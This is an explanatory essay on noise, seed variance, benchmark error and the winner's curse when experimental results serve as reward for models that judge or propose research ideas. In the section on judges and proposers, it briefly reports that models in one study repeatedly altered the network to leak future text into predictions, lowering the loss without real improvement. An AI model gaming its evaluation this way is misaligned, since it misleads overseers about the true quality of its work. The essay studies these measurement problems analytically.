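# Noise, cost and scale mismatch in experimental results used as reward for research judgment

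## How experimental results become a reward for research judgment

Research judgment, which many researchers call research taste, is the ability to tell, before running an experiment, which ideas will work and which are worth testing. It matters most where ideas are much easier to produce than to test. In machine learning, language models can now write hundreds of plausible proposals for a single problem, but testing each one still takes code, time and graphics processors (GPUs). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an account of how much of the company's research its Claude models already do, lists taste and judgment among the advantages that people still have over the models. *TastyBench*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, splits taste into a strategic part (which problem to work on) and a tactical part (how to approach it). Experimental results bear mainly on the tactical part, which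 is judging whether a change will improve the score, given a problem, a way of scoring solutions and a baseline (the existing method that a new one has to beat).

A model can learn research judgment from opinions. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained one model to predict which of two papers gathers more citations, then used its predictions to reward a second model that proposes ideas. *TIGER* (2026) uses a single researcher's preferences instead of the community's. Opinions are noisy too. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had experienced AI safety researchers compare research proposals and kept only the confident, clear-cut preferences, yet estimated that another researcher would agree with just 77% of them. The alternative is to train on outcomes, which are the measured results of experiments that somebody ran, usually changes in a score against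 the baseline. Outcomes do not depend on how persuasive an idea sounds, but they have measurement error.

### A judge and a proposer

A judge is a model that predicts how well an idea will do, or which of two ideas will do better, and it can learn from other people's past experiments. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, extracted competing ideas and their results from conference papers and trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs. Each pair is labeled by majority vote over benchmarks (standard test sets), so an idea that wins on four benchmarks out of five is labeled the better one. They paired ideas only within one paper, because results from two papers can differ due to data preprocessing or hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that an experimenter fixes before training. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026),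 in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, accepted that risk to get finer labels. Their 11,488 pairs come from public leaderboards. Each pair compares two ideas on a single benchmark, and the two scores may well come from different laboratories.

In both cases the judge sees a goal $g$ and two descriptions, $h_A$ and $h_B$, and must output one bit $y$, the winner. This needs no new experiments, but the judge inherits any errors in the old ones and any mistakes in copying their results. When Wen and colleagues had annotators recheck samples of their test pairs, the annotators still found 11% of the labels wrong in the first round and 2.5% in the fourth. The most common mistake was getting the direction of a metric backwards, which reverses the label. The training pairs were not checked this way.

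A proposer generates ideas, and its reward comes from running them. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a proposer's text into code, runs the experiment and returns the score as the reward for reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more probable. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of ideas and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In *Scientist World*, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) trained a small proposer on 1,500 ideas whose results they already had, then gave its new ideas to one fixed frontier model to implement, so that differences in the final scores would come from the ideas.

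A lucky run gives the judge a wrong label, but it rewards the proposer for producing similar ideas. Because the proposer also determines which experiments run next, it can drift towards ideas that score well only because of measurement errors. While Si and colleagues were developing their system, models several times changed the network in a way that leaked future text into the prediction, which lowers the loss without improving anything. The researchers prevented this by fixing the evaluation procedure.

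### One idea, from text to reward

In the study by Si and colleagues, the model Claude-4.5-Opus proposed an idea for pretraining, the initial stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large text collection. The idea was to mix the previous two or three tokens into the current one before each attention layer, where the network draws on earlier text. Turning this idea into a reward takes several steps, and each can introduce an error.

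To turn an idea into code, a language model receives the idea and the baseline code and writes ten versions of the change in parallel. It gets up to two revisions to fix any version that does not fit the existing code, and the system keeps the first version that fits. The idea leaves many details open, such as how to initialise the mixing weights, so different versions are different experiments. *AIM* (2026), a formal treatment of automated research, writes this step as a function $z = g(x)$ that yields a single program $z$ for each idea $x$, which is a convenient simplification given that the model writes ten versions. The success rate also depends on which model writes the code. Ideas from Claude-4.5-Sonnet produced a valid pretraining result 90% of the time when Sonnet implemented them and 78% of the time when GPT-5 did. On the study's other problem, training a small model to do mathematics,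 the figures were 84% and 42%.

**Code to settings.** The changed network needs a learning rate and other hyperparameters. If it runs with values that suited the baseline, the result may understate the idea's value. If the proposal includes better values, the idea gets credit for gains that come from tuning. Si and colleagues allowed such proposals because they put no limits on what counts as an idea.

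The experiment trains a network of 124 million parameters for 25 minutes on 8 GPUs. This is a proxy run, a cheaper substitute for an experiment at the target scale, where the idea would actually be used. Si and colleagues acknowledge that their best small-scale ideas may not work at larger scales. Anthropic describes a similar case, in which Claude agents working on a safety problem closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The fixed time limit also penalizes slow code, which completes fewer training steps in 25 minutes and so ends with a worse loss, even if the idea is sound.

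Random numbers set the network's starting weights and the order of its training data, so a different random seed gives a different final network. The run's score is the validation loss, the network's average error in predicting text it did not train on (lower is better). That text is a finite sample, so another sample would have given a slightly different score.

The study converts each run's loss into a reward of $1/\text{loss}$, or 0 if the run fails. The baseline's loss of 3.255 gives a reward of 0.307. The best recipe that any model found in the study's separate evolutionary search has a loss of 3.141, which gives 0.318. That recipe therefore raises the reward by 0.011 over the baseline, while a crash lowers it by 0.307, roughly 27 times as much. For ideas that only match the baseline, a fall in the completion rate from 90% to 78% lowers the expected reward by 0.037, over three times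 what the best recipe would add. The conversion adds no noise, but it determines how much each earlier error affects the reward, and here the reward depends mostly on whether the code runs.

Other designs weigh the errors differently. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), two reviewers assess each proposal, the code must pass integration and speed checks before training, and all candidates train with equal compute. The reward is for improving on the best model known when the round began. It is never negative, so a broken run and one that falls slightly short of that model presumably both earn nothing.

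### The measured gain as a sum

Call the measured gain $m$, counted so that positive means better than the baseline. It breaks down as

$$m = \tau + d_{\text{scale}} + d_{\text{impl}} + d_{\text{tune}} + e_{\text{seed}} + e_{\text{bench}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the true gain: what the idea would add at the target scale with sound code and good settings, averaged over all seeds and over unlimited test data. The other terms come from giving up these ideal conditions one at a time:

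- $d_{\text{scale}}$ is the change in the gain from running small;
- $d_{\text{impl}}$ is the further change from using the code that the implementer actually wrote;
- $d_{\text{tune}}$ is the change from using the settings that the run actually had, for the idea and for the baseline;
- $e_{\text{seed}}$ is the change from using particular seeds in place of the average over all of them (seed variance is the spread that this term produces);
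- $e_{\text{bench}}$ is the change from scoring on a finite test set, the benchmark noise.

Because each term is the gap between two neighbouring conditions, the sum is exact and requires no assumptions about how machine learning works. The order of the conditions is a convention, however. If a bug does harm only at a high learning rate, the loss is attributed to implementation or to tuning depending on which condition one gives up first.

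The terms can offset one another, as in this invented example, where gains are in thousandths of validation loss. An idea has a true gain of 10. Testing it at small scale adds 8 to the measured gain, a mediocre implementation subtracts 6, and settings that suit the baseline subtract 5. The seed happens to add 7, and the test sample subtracts 2. The measured gain is 12, which looks like a good estimate of 10, but a second run with a new seed and new test data could easily give 0. The average of very many such runs would be 7, which is still 3 below the true gain.

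### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Four statistical terms are enough to make this precise. The mean is the average value. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and gives the typical distance from the mean in the original units. Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two quantities rise and fall together.

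JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of the error that varies unpredictably when one repeats the measurement, with an expected value generally assumed to be zero. Systematic error is the rest. If one run has a random error with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ independent runs has variance $\sigma^2/n$, and if the systematic errors add up to $b$, the mean squared error of that average is

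$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

In the invented example, $b = 8 - 6 - 5 = -3$. Suppose the seed and test sample together produce a standard deviation of 8, every run uses a new seed and new test data, and each run uses as much compute as one of Si and colleagues' 25-minute experiments on 8 GPUs.

| Runs averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Typical total error | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
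| 1 | 8 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.0 | 13 |
| 16 | 2 | 3.6 | 53 |
| 64 | 1 | 3.2 | 213 |

The first three extra runs reduce the error more than the next sixty, and the error never falls below 3 however many runs are added. Extra runs help even less when their random errors are correlated. If the errors of 16 runs have a pairwise correlation of 0.25, their average is only as accurate as the average of 3.4 independent runs.

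Which errors count as random depends on what the experimenter repeats. Repeating a run with new seeds averages out only $e_{\text{seed}}$. If every run uses the same test set, the benchmark noise they share behaves like a systematic error. Using new implementers averages out the differences between them, but part of $d_{\text{impl}}$ remains because bugs usually make results worse. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that data sampling, initialisation and hyperparameter choice all affect comparisons markedly. They also found that letting more of these sources vary brought a low-compute estimate closer to the ideal one, with a 51-fold saving in compute. The added variation helps because the errors then differ between runs, so averaging can remove them.

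Some errors affect all candidates equally. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test set. They write the measured gain of candidate $k$ as $\hat\Delta_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k$, where $\Delta_k$ is the true effect, $\eta_k$ is the candidate's own error and $c$ is an error that all candidates share because they are compared with the same baseline on the same test items. If the baseline scores too high by luck, every candidate looks worse by the same amount. This shared error doesn't change the ranking of the candidates, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average, but it distorts the decision whether to replace the baseline.

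Training on outcomes mostly repeats across ideas, not across runs of one idea, and this changes which errors survive. Suppose that a judge sees a description $x$ and learns to predict measured gains with the smallest squared error. With unlimited data its prediction approaches the average measured gain of ideas that have that description:

$$E[m \mid x] = E[\tau \mid x] + E[d_{\text{scale}} \mid x] + E[d_{\text{impl}} \mid x] + E[d_{\text{tune}} \mid x].$$

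Over many experiments, seed variance averages out, and so does benchmark noise if the test sets vary. Other errors average out only if their mean is zero for every kind of idea. If the judge can predict from an idea's description that it will look good in a small run, or that a language model will implement it incorrectly, it learns these errors along with the true gains, and more data of the same kind strengthens the bias. A scale error that seems random in one experiment can therefore systematically bias a judge trained on ten thousand.

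Random error also matters a good deal, because many real improvements are tiny. In the runs that *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) examines, almost every serious candidate's overall score was within the noise of the baseline.

### Outcomes against the expert prior

The expert prior is what a skilled researcher would predict about an idea before seeing any result, and forming it takes a few minutes of thought. Wen and colleagues asked 25 experts to judge 45 difficult pairs of ideas from natural language processing, with five experts per pair. The majority vote was right 48.9% of the time. With 45 pairs the standard error is about 7.5 percentage points, so the true figure could be 40% or 60%. Individual experts agreed with their own majority 75.1% of the time, compared with the 69% expected from five people tossing coins. On these pairs, at least, the experts had little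 basis for their predictions. The same may not be true of researchers choosing among changes to a system they work on every day.

Enough good runs can measure one idea more accurately than an expert can guess. But research judgment concerns ideas that nobody has tested yet, and an outcome helps with those only through what a model learns from it about other ideas. The question is when a collection of outcomes, given their errors and cost, lets a model predict the true gain of the next idea better than a skilled researcher could without them.

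## Seed variance and benchmark noise in a single result

$e_{\text{seed}}$ and $e_{\text{bench}}$ are the easiest errors in a measured gain to study, because they show up when an experimenter repeats an experiment without changing the idea. Their size determines how often a single comparison ranks two ideas in the wrong order, and how well even a perfect judge could predict the recorded results.

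### Where the randomness comes from

Random numbers set the starting weights and the data order, and in many recipes they also act during training, for example by switching off some of the network's units at each step (dropout). To measure the noise from one source, an experimenter repeats the training with new random numbers for that source alone and takes the standard deviation of the scores. In 2021 Bouthillier and colleagues repeated the training 200 times per source on five tasks, including image and text classification. Drawing a different sample of the data changed the scores most. New starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as a new data order. Most deep learning evaluations at the time varied only the starting weights, so they missed most of the noise. The total variance was about as large as the published improvements on the same benchmarks.

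Fixing every seed does not always make a run repeatable, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. Bouthillier and colleagues could not make their image segmentation task fully reproducible even with all seeds fixed. Their results also changed with the GPU model, driver and PyTorch version, so they ran each task on one kind of machine. They did not measure how much variance the GPU model adds. An automated system that sends experiments to whichever machines are free would add this variation to its rewards.

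Language models show the same effects at larger sizes. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. When training has several stages, the measured noise depends on which stage the experimenter repeats. *GSLM2* (2026) studied speech models in which an encoder turns sound into a representation and a language model then learns from it. The encoder stage accounted for 67% to 98% of the training variance, depending on the metric, so training one encoder and repeating only the language model stage would have missed most of the noise.

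Scoring the finished model adds more noise, partly because the test set is finite. A language model also usually samples its answers, so it can get the same question right once and wrong the next time.

### The standard error of a score and of a difference

The standard error of a score is the standard deviation it would have over many repetitions of the test with new questions. For a model that answers a share $p$ of $N$ independent questions correctly, the binomial formula gives

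$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

A score of 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points by the binomial formula. Bouthillier and colleagues compared this formula with the spread they got by resampling the data in three classification tasks, and the two matched well. If a model's mistakes cluster, for instance because several questions share a passage, the true spread is wider than the formula gives.

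The formula covers sampled answers as well as the choice of questions, as Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains with the law of total variance. Let $p_x$ be the probability that the model answers question $x$ correctly. Then

$$p(1-p) = \operatorname{Var}_x[p_x] + E_x[p_x(1-p_x)].$$

Benchmark noise has two parts. Data noise comes from questions being easier or harder, and prediction noise comes from sampling the answers. A model that always solves one half of the questions and never the other has only data noise, while a model with a 50% chance of solving each question has only prediction noise. Both have the same standard error on a single test, but asking each question many times and averaging reduces the standard error only for the second model.

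Repeating a benchmark with different sampling seeds doesn't measure the error that comes from having few questions. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) sampled 32 answers to each of 30 competition mathematics problems and repeated this with three sampling seeds. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points. But the binomial standard error for 30 questions at 44% accuracy is 9 points, and sampling more answers doesn't reduce the part that comes from having only 30 questions.

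For the difference between two models' scores, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}(A-B) = \sqrt{\text{SE}(A)^2 + \text{SE}(B)^2 - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)}.$$

Covariance measures how much the two scores rise and fall together. If the models answer different questions, it is zero, and the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of one score. On HumanEval that is 5.5 points, so a difference must be at least about 11 points to pass the usual 5% significance test. If both models answer the same questions, hard ones lower both scores and the covariance is positive. Wang puts the required difference at about 8 points for such a paired comparison, and at 2 to 4 points if the experimenter also averages many answers per question. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, he found that with one answer per question, the paired difference generally has about the same standard error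 as a single score.

If the seed standard deviation is $\sigma$, two independently trained runs of one recipe differ by an amount with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. Estimating $\sigma$ takes more than one training run, because a seed shifts many answers together. Sampled answers are independent from question to question, so Wang can estimate prediction noise from how answers to each question vary, which is far more precise than comparing a few total scores. When Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, one question-answering benchmark gave more significant differences than chance would produce, and HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, gave fewer. An error bar calculated from the test questions therefore may or may not be wide enough to cover variation between seeds.

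### A true gain of half a point

Suppose an idea has a true gain of 0.5 points, the seed standard deviation is 1 point, and there are no other errors. A researcher trains once with the idea and once without it. The measured gain $m$ has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2+1^2} = 1.41$. If it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the comparison ranks the pair wrongly with probability

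$$P(m<0) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\tau}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(-0.354) \approx 0.36,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $z$. The experiment is wrong 36% of the time, and a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time.

Averaging $n$ runs per arm (with the idea and without it) reduces the standard error of the measured gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A test at the 5% level counts a gain as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the test to succeed 80% of the time (80% power), the true gain has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, because a normal variable exceeds its mean minus 0.84 standard deviations 80% of the time. The true gain must therefore equal $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors:

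$$\tau = 2.80\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = 2\left(\frac{2.80\,\sigma}{\tau}\right)^2 \approx \frac{15.7}{(\tau/\sigma)^2}.$$

With $\tau/\sigma = 0.5$ this gives 62.8, which rounds up to 63 runs per arm, or 126 in total. The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the gain.

| True gain, in seed standard deviations | Wrong ranking with one run per arm | Runs per arm for a wrong ranking 5% of the time | Runs per arm to detect the gain |
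|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 43% | 87 | 252 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 22 | 63 |
| 1 | 24% | 6 | 16 |
| 2 | 8% | 2 | 4 |

The last column is slightly optimistic in its lower rows, since an experimenter with four runs also has to estimate $\sigma$ from them.

Getting the order right takes about a third as many runs as detecting the gain, and training a model doesn't require either for any single pair. A verdict that is right 64% of the time is still informative, and training can pool thousands of them, though the wrong ones slow learning down. A single run is a poor basis for a decision about one idea. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated researchers who accept a new method when one run of it beats one run of the old method by about the size of a typical published improvement. These researchers accepted about 10% of the methods that were no better and missed about 75% of those with a meaningful advantage.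 An advantage counted as meaningful if the new method wins at least 75% of single-run comparisons, which takes a true gain of about 0.95 seed standard deviations, more than the half-point gain.

The test set also has to be large enough. By Wang's rule of thumb, detecting a half-point difference with the same power takes about 78,000 questions, assuming 50% accuracy and one answer per question. Averaging several answers per question can reduce that number a lot. On one small benchmark, 63 runs per arm might show only that the idea helps on that benchmark's questions.

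### Two groups that measured their own noise

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. For weeks they blamed disappointing accuracy on their training data and built five more datasets. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights of the added parameters and the order of the data. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7. The model always chose its most probable next token, so random sampling of answers did not contribute to these differences. Every data or recipe effect they had measured was smaller than that range, and they withdrew five conclusions. For example, choosing training examples by a quality score gave 69.5, and choosing the same number at random gave 69.0.

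The paper describes the training variance as roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points, but this seems to compare a range with a confidence interval. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% interval, the standard error is 1.7 points and the seed standard deviation is about 2.5 times as large. Three runs are too few to estimate that ratio well. The paper's 95% interval for the seed standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 16.

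The three scores also don't look normally distributed. In the low run, the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, and its logic score fell by about 20 points. If training occasionally fails like this, a formula that assumes a normal distribution gives only a rough estimate of how often a pair comes out wrong. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that 90% power would require about 11 runs per arm for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points, more than they could run in either case. They could still detect one accuracy effect, from adding a second training phase, because they could estimate it across 15 separately trained models. Those models used different recipes, so each run served several comparisons.

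Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured a larger effect in *ReScraper*. They built a small model that cleans web pages for pretraining, and judged it by how well other models learn from the cleaned text. They trained 400-million-parameter models with five seeds on text cleaned by their model and five on text cleaned by UltraX, an earlier method. The score was accuracy over 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1.

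| Training text | Mean score | Standard deviation over seeds | Closest run to the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReScraper | 0.1539 | 0.0039 | 0.1483 (lowest) |
| UltraX | 0.1416 | 0.0036 | 0.1455 (highest) |

The two groups of runs do not overlap. They differ by 3.3 seed standard deviations, and the difference is significant at the 0.1% level. If the true gap is that large, comparing one run from each group would give the wrong ranking only about 1% of the time.

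However, UltraX was a weak baseline at this scale. Three other methods scored higher than it in single runs, which Yu and colleagues did not repeat. The best of them scored 0.1465. ReScraper's lead over that method is 0.0069, which is only 1.3 standard deviations, because the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.0053 here. Yu and colleagues also did not measure seed variance at their larger scales. A 400-million-parameter run took 26 GPU-hours and a 1.4-billion-parameter run took 240, so the ten runs at the smaller size used about as much compute as one at the larger size.

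### Reliability limits what a judge can explain

A judge learns from many ideas, so what matters is how the noise compares with the real differences between them. Set the systematic errors aside for a moment and write $m = \tau + e$, where $e$ is the random error. Across a collection of ideas, the variance of the measured gains is the variance of the true gains plus that of the errors. Reliability is the share that is real:

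$$R = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\tau)}{\operatorname{Var}(\tau)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}.$$

Suppose true gains vary between ideas with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the seed standard deviation is still 1 point. If each idea has one run and its own baseline run, reliability is $R = 0.25/(0.25+2) = 0.11$. If all ideas share one baseline run, its error doesn't affect the comparison between them, so $R = 0.25/(0.25+1) = 0.20$. With a shared baseline, four runs per idea raise $R$ to 0.5.

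Reliability is also the largest share of the variance that any judge can explain. The judge makes a prediction $f(x)$ from the idea's description $x$, which contains no information about the luck of a future run. Its mean squared error is therefore

$$E[(m-f)^2] = E[(\tau-f)^2] + \operatorname{Var}(e) \ge \operatorname{Var}(e),$$

and the share of variance it explains is

$$1-\frac{E[(m-f)^2]}{\operatorname{Var}(m)} \le 1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(e)}{\operatorname{Var}(m)} = R.$$

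In the shared-baseline example, a judge that predicted every true gain exactly would explain only 20% of the variance in the results, and its predictions would correlate with them at $\sqrt{0.2} = 0.45$. Noise also limits how accurate a judge can appear when it picks the better of two ideas. If true gains and errors are normal, a perfect judge would agree with the single-run result on a share $\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt{R}$ of pairs, which is 65% for $R = 0.2$. A test accuracy of 65% could therefore mean a mediocre judge with clean labels or a perfect judge with noisy ones. Repeating the runs behind the test pairs is one way to find out which.

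One can estimate reliability by running every idea twice with new seeds and correlating the two sets of results. If the errors are independent, only the true gains make the results agree, and the correlation equals $R$. With systematic errors included, the correlation also reflects anything else that repeats, such as a bug in an idea's code or a gain that exists only in small models. Reliability also depends on which ideas are tested. Noise that hides the differences between small adjustments hardly matters when good ideas are mixed with disastrous ones, so a reward that depends mostly on whether the code runs can be very reliable.

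### Signal and noise in a benchmark

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the choice of benchmark. It defines signal as the largest difference between the scores of any two models in a group trained with similar compute, divided by the group's mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), divided by the mean of those scores. The ratio of signal to noise serves the same purpose as reliability, but it measures the differences between models with a range instead of a variance.

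One test of the signal-to-noise ratio used models trained on 25 different text collections. It measured decision accuracy, which is how often the scores of small models (60 to 750 million parameters) ranked two collections in the same order as the scores of models with 1 billion parameters. Across benchmarks, neither signal nor noise alone correlated with decision accuracy, but their ratio explained 63% of its variation. A benchmark therefore needs differences between models that are large compared with its own fluctuations. HellaSwag scores were steady but close together, while scores on the science test ARC Challenge were far apart but fluctuated widely.

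Measuring noise from the checkpoints of a single run takes much less compute than training many models. To test whether it works, Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders, which took about 23,000 GPU-hours. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints of one run also varied more between runs. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise explained 82% of the variation in noise from starting weights and 86% of the variation in noise from data order.

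This shows that checkpoint noise can be used to identify noisy benchmarks, but not that it is equal in size to seed noise. Neighbouring checkpoints share their starting weights and nearly all of their training, so the differences between them don't include the random variation they share. Calculating the number of runs per arm requires the actual seed standard deviation, so it seems reasonable to choose a benchmark using checkpoint noise and then do a few repeated runs on it with different seeds.

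### Less noise for the same compute

Paired comparison works for seeds as well as for questions. If the idea and the baseline share a seed, and their scores have a correlation $r$ across seeds, the variance of the measured gain falls from $2\sigma^2$ to $2\sigma^2(1-r)$. At a correlation of 0.75, the half-point gain would need 16 pairs of runs instead of 63. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), which tests brief training on an artificial language before ordinary text, shows such an effect. Over three seeds the baseline scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, while the gain was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. If the paired runs had been unrelated, the gains would have had about three times the spread, although three seeds are too few for a firm figure. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the gain still ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single seed could have given either sign.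 Each pair needs a different seed, or every pair repeats the same luck. Sharing seeds probably helps less when the idea changes the network's shape, because the same random numbers then produce different starting weights.

Averaging scores over a run's last checkpoints requires only extra evaluation. When Heineman and colleagues did this for both the small and the large models, decision accuracy on the average of 30 benchmarks rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The difference was 1.7 standard errors with paired questions, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. A seed that makes the whole run worse affects all five checkpoints, so averaging them does not replace repeating the training with different seeds.

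A continuous metric often reduces noise much more. An accuracy score records only whether an answer is right, and small models fail most hard questions whichever idea is being tested. Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, divided by the answer's length. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva MATH, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 1.9 to 88.6. Decision accuracy, when using 150-million-parameter models to predict rankings at 1 billion parameters, rose from 51%, about chance, to 90%.

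Validation loss can be even steadier. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), models of 1.5 billion parameters trained on three separately drawn pools of text had losses near 3.0, with standard deviations between 0.0002 and 0.0032. The best recipe that Si and colleagues found in their pretraining search lowered the loss by 0.114, at least 35 times those standard deviations, though on a different model. However, a continuous metric may measure something slightly different from what the researcher wants. *Physics of Language Models* also reports that perplexity, a transformed loss, stays fairly stable across seeds, but calls it an unreliable indicator of capability when used alone. Using loss as the reward can therefore reduce random error but introduce systematic error.

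Using better questions also helps, sometimes even when it means using fewer. Heineman and colleagues ranked the subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, by signal-to-noise ratio and kept the top 16, which raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over the full exam. An earlier audit had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 subjects, and half of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. The binomial formula favours larger tests because it treats every question as equally good at separating good models from bad ones. Questions with wrong answer keys are worse at this, and adding them can make a benchmark worse at ranking ideas.

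## The winner's curse: why the best measured result overstates the idea

Random error averages out over many runs of one idea, but not when a researcher runs many ideas once each and picks the best result, because lucky runs are more likely than unlucky ones to come out on top. This effect, called the winner's curse, makes the winning score overstate how good the idea is, even if each measurement is right on average.

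*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the effect for decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the highest. In the simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but slowly. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction that recalculated it for options with different true values. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average, not 0.22 as the original paper reported. When they are three standard deviations apart, the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time, and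 the average overestimate falls to 0.07.

### How much of the lead is real

Suppose $K$ ideas have true gains $\tau$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Each measured gain $m$ adds an independent error with standard deviation $e$, and everything follows a normal distribution. The measured gains then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$. Let $\kappa_K$ be the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal variables, which is 1.03 for $K=4$ and 1.77 for $K=16$. On average, the winner's measured gain exceeds the mean by

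$$\text{measured lead} = \kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}.$$

To see how much of this is real, take the best prediction of an idea's true gain from its measured gain. For normal variables it is a straight line:

$$E[\tau \mid m] = \mu + R\,(m-\mu), \qquad R = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}.$$

$R$ is the reliability from the previous section. The formula applies to the winner as well, because the choice depends only on the measured gains, and these say nothing more about the winner's true gain than its own $m$ does. The winner's true lead is therefore $R$ times its measured lead:

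$$\text{true lead} = \kappa_K\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

With 16 ideas and $s=e=1$ point, the measured lead is $1.77 \times 1.41 = 2.50$ points, and half of it, 1.25 points, is real. A researcher who could see the true gains would pick an idea 1.77 points above the mean, so the noise reduces the real improvement by 0.52 points.

Hu and Tang point out that animal breeders have long used the same formula. When breeders select the parents with the highest milk yield, the offspring inherit only a fraction of the parents' advantage. That fraction, the heritability, corresponds to $R$.

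The table compares this case with the noisier example from the previous section, where true gains vary by half a point and reliability is 0.2.

| Ideas tested | Measured lead, $s=e=1$ | Real part | Measured lead, $s=0.5$, $e=1$ | Real part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.97 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.80 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.62 | 0.72 |

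Testing more ideas finds better ones, but it also increases the overstatement. In the noisier case, the best of 1,000 ideas appears to lead by 3.6 points when its true lead is 0.7. These figures depend on the normal distribution. If a few ideas are truly exceptional, a very high score is more likely to be real (see the later section on heavy tails).

### A loop that keeps whatever scores better

Hu and Tang studied what happens when selection repeats. In each generation of their loops, a language model receives its current instruction (the incumbent) and four of its own mistakes, and writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores these on a selection set of $n$ test items, and the best version replaces the incumbent if it scores higher. The loop uses the same $n$ items for all 20 generations. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 held-out items and treated the results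 as their true accuracy.

All four candidates share the error from their common incumbent, so it doesn't affect which of them wins. The rest of the error, which is specific to each candidate, made up 44% to 60% of the error variance in these runs. Only this part of the error enters the denominator of the fraction $R$ for choosing among the candidates, so the ranking is more reliable than the measured gain over the incumbent.

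Accepting only changes with a positive measured gain adds to the bias when most changes are harmful. A rewrite that is truly worse than the incumbent by one standard deviation of the noise, $e$, looks better 16% of the time. In those cases its error averages $1.53e$, so the loop records an average gain of $0.53e$ when the true change is a loss of $e$. Harmful changes were common after the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, which often helped. Only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and the task. With 16 selection items, the winner's true lead over its generation's average was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. The normal model predicted this fraction across nine settings with an average error of 0.064.

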